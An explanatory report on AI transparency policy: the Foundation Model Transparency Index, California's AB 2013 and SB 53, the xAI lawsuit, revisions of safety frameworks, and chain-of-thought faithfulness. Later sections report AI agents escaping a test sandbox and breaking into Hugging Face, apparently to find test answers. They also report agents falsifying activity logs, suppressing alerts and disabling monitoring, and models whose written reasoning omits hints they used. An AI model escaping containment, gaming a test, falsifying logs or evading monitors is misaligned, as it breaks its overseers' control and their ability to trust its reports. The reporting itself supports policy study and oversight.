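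One upstream indicator, "Crawling", covers whether a company discloses the name of the program that collects web pages for it and how website owners can opt out. OpenAI discloses both in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which it published for the EU. OpenAI designed its crawler, GPTBot, to obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what crawlers may collect. A statement like this should earn the point, although it doesn't reveal which websites OpenAI crawled.

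For the first edition, the team scored ten companies using public information it had compiled, and let them dispute their scores before publication. In 2024 it asked companies to report on their own practices, which allowed them to disclose information they had never published. It asked again in 2025, but only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team compiled the information for six companies itself and used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed.

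| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the team for the other six |

### Why the average fell

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Mistral's score fell 37 points from 2024, Meta's fell 29 and OpenAI's fell 14.

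Not all of this decline means that companies became more secretive. The team changed the indicators for the first time in 2025, adding new topics and demanding more useful detail on several old ones, so a company could publish exactly what it had published before and still lose points. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and all of them did badly: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The 13 companies had about 529 points in total, so the nine that the team had also scored in 2024 averaged

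(529 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49.

Leaving out the newcomers therefore removes about half of the fall from 58. The comparison is still imperfect, because the 2024 average included five companies that the team did not score again.

Who writes the report also matters. In 2024, companies disclosed new information in their reports on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which earned three of them roughly half their points. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored considerably higher than those that didn't. Mistral wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of its fall. But Anthropic also stopped and lost only five points, while Meta wrote a report in both years and still lost 29. Stricter indicators cannot fully explain the falls either, since IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved substantially under them.

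The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and electricity (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) it had used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many upstream points as the rest, possibly in part because corporate customers can ask questions before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

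### What a score leaves out

A company can earn a point with a false statement if the researchers don't notice the mistake. For example, a company earns the point for the energy indicator by disclosing how much energy it used, even if the figure is wrong.

The total also doesn't show which information a company disclosed. One company could score 40 by satisfying all 34 upstream indicators and six others, and another by satisfying all 36 downstream indicators and four others. A novelist who wants to know what went into a model would learn a lot from the first company's disclosures and almost nothing from the second's.

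A high score also does not mean that a model is safe. A developer earns the point for risk evaluation by testing its model before release and publishing the results, even if they are alarming. A more careful developer that keeps its results private does not earn that point.

The researchers designed the Index to measure disclosure, not safety. It has influenced companies: every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 published new information, and some set up internal processes for answering the team's questions. But the team can penalize companies only through bad publicity, and most of the companies it contacted in 2025 did not agree to submit a report. Where companies gain little from volunteering information, the remaining option is to require it by law.

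### California's training data law

California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to systems released since 2022, including free ones. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the summary must cover 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) explains that the legislature wanted consumers to be able to compare competing systems.

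The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, report that after industry objections, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed developers to give general ranges for the number of data points, and limited the bill to generative AI.

OpenAI's posting, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all its systems in a few short paragraphs. The company lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. It gives the total as "trillions of tokens" and says that some of the data may be copyrighted or personal. The posting names no dataset and does not distinguish between models. Google's statement is similarly brief, covers products from Search to YouTube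 to Gemini, and says that its datasets "may include or reference" protected material. Anthropic gave more detail than either, but Shen and colleagues consider all three postings too vague to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

The EU's AI Act requires a comparable summary, and the European Commission published a standard form for it in July 2025. OpenAI had to give more information about GPT-6 Astra on this form. The company names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and three of its earlier models that generated synthetic data, and confirms that it trained on some users' interactions with ChatGPT. But in the section for the most relevant websites, it lists only categories, such as "legal and government resources".

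The two documents also give different dates. In the California document, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018, but on the European form it dates its crawled data from about March 2013. The earlier date might refer to old web pages that OpenAI obtained later, but neither document explains the difference.

### What a novelist can learn about her book

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between the goal of a disclosure law and the information the law requires. Copyright protection, one of the goals lawmakers discussed for AB 2013, is an example. Suppose a novelist suspects that OpenAI trained a model on her book without permission.

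| What she needs to know | What AB 2013 requires | What OpenAI posted |
|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI used her novel | Whether the datasets include any copyrighted material | Some of the data may be copyrighted |
| Where its copy came from | The sources or owners of the datasets | Public sources, partners, users and trainers |
| Whether OpenAI had a licence for it | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Some data came through partners, whom it does not name |
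| When OpenAI used it | When the developer first used the datasets | First use of any dataset in 2021 |

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or draws something, so almost any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted work. Every major developer can truthfully say that its training data may include some, but a novelist can't learn from that statement whether the data includes her book.

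She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which would let her submit her text and find out whether the training data contain it. They know of no current policy that requires this. A match would also be hard to define. Suppose the search looks for any eight consecutive words from the novel. If someone had changed every eighth word in the copy that OpenAI used, the longest unchanged passage would be seven words, and the search would find nothing, even though any reader would still recognise the book.

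The model's output cannot settle the question either. A model may have trained on the novel without ever reproducing it. Ken Liu and other researchers have also shown that language models can complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, by combining fragments from elsewhere.

Even if she learned that OpenAI had used her novel, she might have no legal claim. American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and lawyers still disagree about when this covers training. Even so, knowing whether OpenAI had used it could help her decide whether to sue, ask for a licence or keep crawlers away from her website.

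If she sues, she can demand much more than AB 2013 requires, but she may still not get a full answer. When Meta was sued over copyright, it identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period that it had used for training. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

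A later California bill addressed the novelist's question more directly. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer failed to give them the required list of materials or notice. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel urged lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Wu (2025) in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*.

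### xAI's trade-secret lawsuit

A law that required OpenAI to disclose more to the novelist might also reveal more to its competitors. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, makes this objection even to AB 2013. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief summary of its training data the next day. xAI argues that its choice of data is a trade secret, so forcing it to publish this information takes its property without compensation. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and that terms such as "dataset" are too vague.

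On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement of California's AI training data law against xAI while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He was also not persuaded that the word "dataset" was vague, since xAI used it with ease throughout its complaint.

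The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than political speech, and rejected xAI's argument that no consumer could use them to evaluate a model. But he did not decide whether the law required more than necessary, and he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. By 28 November it had not published a decision, so developers must still post their summaries. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports.

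Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the case could invalidate or weaken AI transparency rules across the country, possibly including California's requirement that frontier developers publish safety frameworks. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state, arguing in its amicus brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

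xAI's objection is stronger the more detail the state demands. A rival would learn almost nothing from paragraphs like OpenAI's, but a full list of datasets, with their sizes and cleaning methods, could save it months of experiments. Developers may also spend less on finding good data if rivals can copy what they find.

The objection is weaker against a service that tells authors whether a developer used their work. A competitor could still reconstruct much of the dataset by submitting millions of documents, so the developer would have to limit searches to people who can show that they own the work. The developer could give the full list to a court or regulator in confidence, as the EU Court of Justice requires of credit agencies that claim secrecy.

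Another argument for disclosure is competition. Shen and colleagues note that some developers have begun making exclusive data deals, and suggest that more openness could help new companies enter the market.

### Enforcing the duty to disclose

Shen and colleagues identify a second problem, an "enforcement gap" between what a law requires on paper and what companies have to do in practice. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. California's attorney general can probably act under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The state's Justice Department has requested money for this work. The novelist could sue under the same law only if the failure to disclose, rather than the use of her book, had cost her money.

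A frank summary of its training data could cost a developer far more than a vague one, because it could help copyright owners sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. At $2,500 per violation, a developer would owe that much under AB 2013 only after 600,000 violations. The European Commission has been able to fine developers over their summaries since August 2026.

An official can easily check whether a company has posted a summary of its training data, but checking whether the summary is accurate requires expertise and usually access to the data. Even agencies with many scientists struggle to verify food labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. It later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained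 only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Technical methods might eventually make some claims about training data easier to check. The novelist could put a unique invented phrase, called a canary, in her text before publishing it, and later test whether a model recognises the phrase. This fails if the developer filters the phrase out. A developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its dataset before training, like the one Kroll and colleagues proposed for software, and later prove that it trained only on that dataset. But cryptographic matching is exact, so the novelist could fail to find her novel if a single comma had been changed.

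### When disclosure changes conduct

The third problem, which Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap", is that even accurate disclosures may not change what companies do. Their argument draws on research about disclosure in other industries. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 transparency policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They concluded that a policy works when people use the information to make different choices and companies respond by improving in the way lawmakers intended. Many policies fail because the information is poor or companies find loopholes.

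Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, arguing that most people find the flood of required information neither understandable nor useful. For example, home loan borrowers in the United States can face 50 different disclosure forms, which have not curbed predatory lending.

Disclosure has sometimes worked, however. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades at the entrance. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. But a 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho (one of Shen's co-authors) and two colleagues found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

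Trans fat labeling is a more encouraging case. From 2006, the United States required food labels to state the amount of trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, and many manufacturers changed their recipes. Between 2000 and 2009, the level of trans fats in the blood of white American adults fell by 58%. Bans in some cities and bad publicity probably also contributed to the fall.

Training data disclosures are much harder for chatbot users to act on than restaurant inspection grades were for diners in Los Angeles. A diner could read one letter, based on an official inspection, and go to another restaurant. A chatbot user would have to interpret a vague description of trillions of tokens that no official has checked, and she may have no real alternative, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can.

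Companies can also respond to a disclosure rule with statements meant to protect themselves. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, since manufacturers were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. Developers are similarly cautious when they write that their data "may" include copyrighted work, which protects them whether the share is 1% or 90%.

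Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure rule have one clear goal, a standard format and an agency able to enforce it. They also want lawmakers to write the rules for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries, such as the Index team, who can interpret technical documents for the public. For copyright, a law could require each developer to publish the percentage of books in its training data that it had licensed, and let an auditor check the figure in confidence. The novelist still wouldn't know whether her own book was included, but journalists could compare developers, and a company with a low percentage could raise it by buying licences.

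## California's law on frontier AI developers

California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data. A second state law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing their models from causing a catastrophe, and to follow those plans. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

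### What developers must publish

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold when the law was new.

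A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and how it will address them. According to O'Melveny, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

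The developer chooses its own tests, decides which results count as dangerous and sets its own safeguards. But it must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about its compliance with the framework.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies usually put this information in a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that they publish with a model.

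Large developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years.

### What only the state receives

| Information | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
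| Critical safety incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |

The summaries of internal use are important because companies often run their strongest models for months before selling them, and no model report is due until release. The public doesn't see the summaries or the incident reports. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly overview of incidents that doesn't identify any company.

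An employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a report is missing. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but the main protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer on another team who saw an AI agent escape from a test might therefore lack these protections.

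Only the state's attorney general can enforce the developers' duties in court. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

### Trust but verify

The law's supporters describe its approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from an expert group Newsom convened. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that legislators trust companies to design their own precautions because the companies have most of the expertise, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to help legislators write better rules later.

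SB 53 does much more to build trust than to verify what developers claim. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, once enough auditors existed, but the legislature dropped that requirement. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. SB 53 does not require anyone to examine a developer's tests before it releases a model. Verification depends on employees who come forward, outsiders who compare a company's documents with its conduct, and an attorney general who investigates.

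New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must maintain a similar framework and reassess it at least once a year. Within five business days of each update, they must send the new version and a changelog of how and why it changed to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can compare versions as they arrive, whereas California relies on developers publishing their frameworks. OpenAI (2025) had asked California to treat companies that signed the EU code as compliant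 with the state's rules.

### A dispute over one sentence

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The allegation concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

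OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading of its promise, an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept it, because OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the more advanced model. A company that interprets its own promise once it becomes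 inconvenient has a strong incentive to choose the less demanding interpretation.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan and change it when necessary, as long as they follow it and are honest about it.

### The missing risk tiers

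The Midas Project's next allegation, in September 2026, depended less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the new law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in this framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

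OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". It said the newer framework explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements.

This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the older assessment gives readers much of the same information, but weak for loss of control, which the Midas Project says is not a category in the Preparedness Framework. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the tiers. Anyone can search the three system cards and see that the tiers are missing, so this allegation is a good example of what outsiders can check when a company makes a specific public promise.

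If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it counted each of the four missing tiers in all three releases, there would be 12 violations and the maximum would be $12 million. That is 2.4% of yearly revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for one as large as OpenAI.

### When the framework itself changes

A watchdog can hold a company only to the current text of its framework, and companies revise their frameworks often. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how well companies tell readers what they have changed. Zhu collected every available version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and compared 710 commitments individually across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies.

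Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, to see whether it covered each material change fully, partially or not at all.

Meta clearly announced a weakening, writing in its changelog that the rule for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, but its changelog entry mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence", so Zhu counted the change as partially announced. OpenAI did not mention that it had replaced a commitment to enable outside research and government access with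 a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

If *A* is the number of announced changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number left out, the silent revision rate is

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*),

lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*).

Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the 12 pairs. These eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which includes the partially announced changes, is therefore 252 / 392 = 64%, and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 118 / 392 = 30%. The other four pairs were all revisions by xAI, which published no account of them.

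Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict count, companies failed to fully identify 70% of these weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures are 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change, but they more often described weakenings in vague terms. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they added.

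### Anthropic's revision from 3.0 to 3.1

Anthropic publishes most revisions of its framework as a redline, a copy with every insertion and deletion marked. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in full. Of the 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same in substance, four became weaker and one was new. The redline marks all five material changes, so both rates are 0% (0 of 5).

Anthropic also described the revision in a changelog and a version history. Together, they made three of the five changes clear. The changelog mentioned a fourth, to how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not the direction of the change. Neither text mentioned the fifth, which affected when a model used inside the company must appear in a risk report. Without the redline, the strict rate is therefore (1 + 1) / 5 = 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 / 5 = 20%.

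A redline also has weaknesses. It marks a corrected date the same way as a dropped safeguard, and even with it a reader could not tell whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened the commitments. Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Its account of that revision was more than 14,000 words long but left out 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

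SB 53 would not have prevented this, because a company can justify changing its framework without listing each change. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change and its direction. The silent share was 67% after the law took effect, compared with 60% before, but eight pairs are too few to show much about the law's influence.

The study's main weakness is that language models did much of the coding. Versions of Claude classified the commitments first and later repeated the work as a check, while Zhu settled the disagreements. No other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Two further Claude models closely matched Zhu on which changes were material, but agreed with Zhu much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partially. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from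 53% to 30%, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to rely on.

### An intrusion that the law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

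At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law defines critical safety incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

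This reading is open to some dispute, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and outside investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. Anyone relying on this provision would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the state has not taken that view.

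The state might have learned something from the quarterly summaries of internal use, since they are the one disclosure under SB 53 that concerns models a company has not released. However, they summarise the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk, so a developer that didn't expect its agents to escape would have had little to report.

The public therefore knows about the intrusion because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to publish more. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. It also asked them not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, and they agreed. Calvin praised their report but noted that it hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

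Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their systems also gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and SB 53 did not require those disclosures either. If a developer has disclosed nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no such incidents or concealed them. New York's hiring law created the same uncertainty about employers that posted no audit.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

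### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, and breaking another statute can count as one.

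OpenAI's public statements are central to the case. Bonta argues that the company assured people it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that this was misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and overlooked signs that agents had escaped. He calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and he notes that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

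Bonta also uses OpenAI's more recent disclosures as evidence, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report published a month later in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

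The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that publishes information willingly may therefore still withhold information from investigators.

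Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the alleged conduct. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had responded openly by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

### Whether disclosure punishes candour

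Pusateri's complaint points to a serious objection to transparency laws. If a prosecutor can quote a company's reports of its own failures, its lawyers will advise it to write fewer of them, and competitors that report less will look safer. Companies also have a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. A promise merely to "consider relevant risks" would be hard to break, while OpenAI faced the allegation about risk tiers only because it had promised to publish them.

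Part of the suit rests on OpenAI's allegedly false assurances, and a company that had described its testing honestly would have less to fear from that claim. There is also little evidence that companies are responding to the law by making vaguer promises. In June 2026, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models may be dishonest in a test and adopted a general criterion of acceptable risk instead. But Google DeepMind had removed a number from one of its thresholds before SB 53 took effect, and in Zhu's sample, 72% of changes after that date weakened a commitment, compared with 78% before.

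The objection is stronger for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. Suppose disclosing an escape would cost a developer $10 million in legal fees and lost contracts, while exposure by someone else would cost $100 million. The developer saves money on average by staying silent if the probability of exposure is below 10%. A law that requires disclosure and adds a $1 million penalty for silence would lower that threshold only to 10 / 101, or about 9.9%, so the penalty barely changes the decision.

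Confidential reporting could change the incentive to stay silent much more. If telling a regulator in private cost the developer only $1 million, staying silent would save it money on average only if the probability of exposure was below 1 / 101, or about 1%. This supports sending incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing them, and requiring reports of near misses as well as disasters. American aviation goes further by generally waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system, which gives investigators far more incidents to learn from.

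SB 53 does not promise developers that their incident reports won't be used against them. California's Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with other state agencies, and a company that has seen Attorney General Rob Bonta quote OpenAI's admissions may doubt that a private report will stay harmless. Legislators could protect the reports while still letting prosecutors sue over the conduct if they prove it with other evidence. The public would then learn less about each incident and would have to trust the office to act on the reports.

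### What needs to stay secret

Some information about frontier models is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how AI agents escaped could help attackers, a description of a company's defences could help someone steal a model, and a full set of tests for biological weapons could show which steps in making them matter most. SB 53 allows developers to redact such information from the documents they publish.

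The permitted grounds for redaction also give a developer a respectable reason to remove embarrassing material. Readers see only the company's description of what is missing, and no official has to compare it with the full text. An attorney general who investigates within five years can demand the original, but first needs a reason to suspect that the redaction is improper.

Security does not justify withholding everything about a risk. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a statement that Astra is in tier two for loss of control, or from a count of how many times agents escaped in a given quarter. Developers could publish such information and give the methods and technical details to the state, or to auditors who can check the figures.

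## The written reasoning of AI models as an explanation of what they do

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a system for monitoring its agents' written reasoning would probably have caught the intrusion at Hugging Face if the system had been running. Most frontier models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If that text accurately described how a model reached its decisions, it would be a ready-made explanation of each one in ordinary language.

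### Working through a problem in writing

A language model asked to multiply 17 by 24 may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Researchers call these intermediate steps a chain of thought. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training teaches models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

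Written reasoning has an advantage over the post hoc explanations that lenders generate for credit scores, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to work out the answer. But the text is only one product of the numerical operations inside the model's neural network. A model assessing a loan application, for example, might write about the applicant's income and missed payments even though her surname changed the decision. The explanation would be unfaithful even if every reason in it were true.

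Davies and Bearman distinguish three kinds of unfaithful reasoning. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, but write words that do not describe that computation. Or its wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see.

Researchers knew about the problem before reasoning models existed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that a superficial cue in a question could determine a model's answer while the written reasoning justified it on other grounds. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and found that models could still reach the right answer, which meant that in those cases the answer did not depend on the written reasoning.

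### The hint test

Nobody can yet read a large model's full computation and compare it with its written reasoning, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and see whether the answer changes to that option. If it does, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

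Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions with four options each, and then add a hint pointing to an option the model did not choose. It switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases. The simplest estimate of faithfulness is

50 / 200 = 25%.

Some of the 200 switches may be due to chance, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the model also switched to one of the two remaining options on 40 questions. Nothing pointed to those options, so these switches were presumably due to chance, at about 20 per option. Chance would then account for about 20 switches to the hinted option too, leaving about 180 caused by the hint. If all 50 mentions belong to those 180 cases, the corrected rate is 50 / 180, or about 28%.

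Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Some were harmless, such as a suggestion from the user, while others gave the model information it was not supposed to use. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For many hints, the rate was below 20%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

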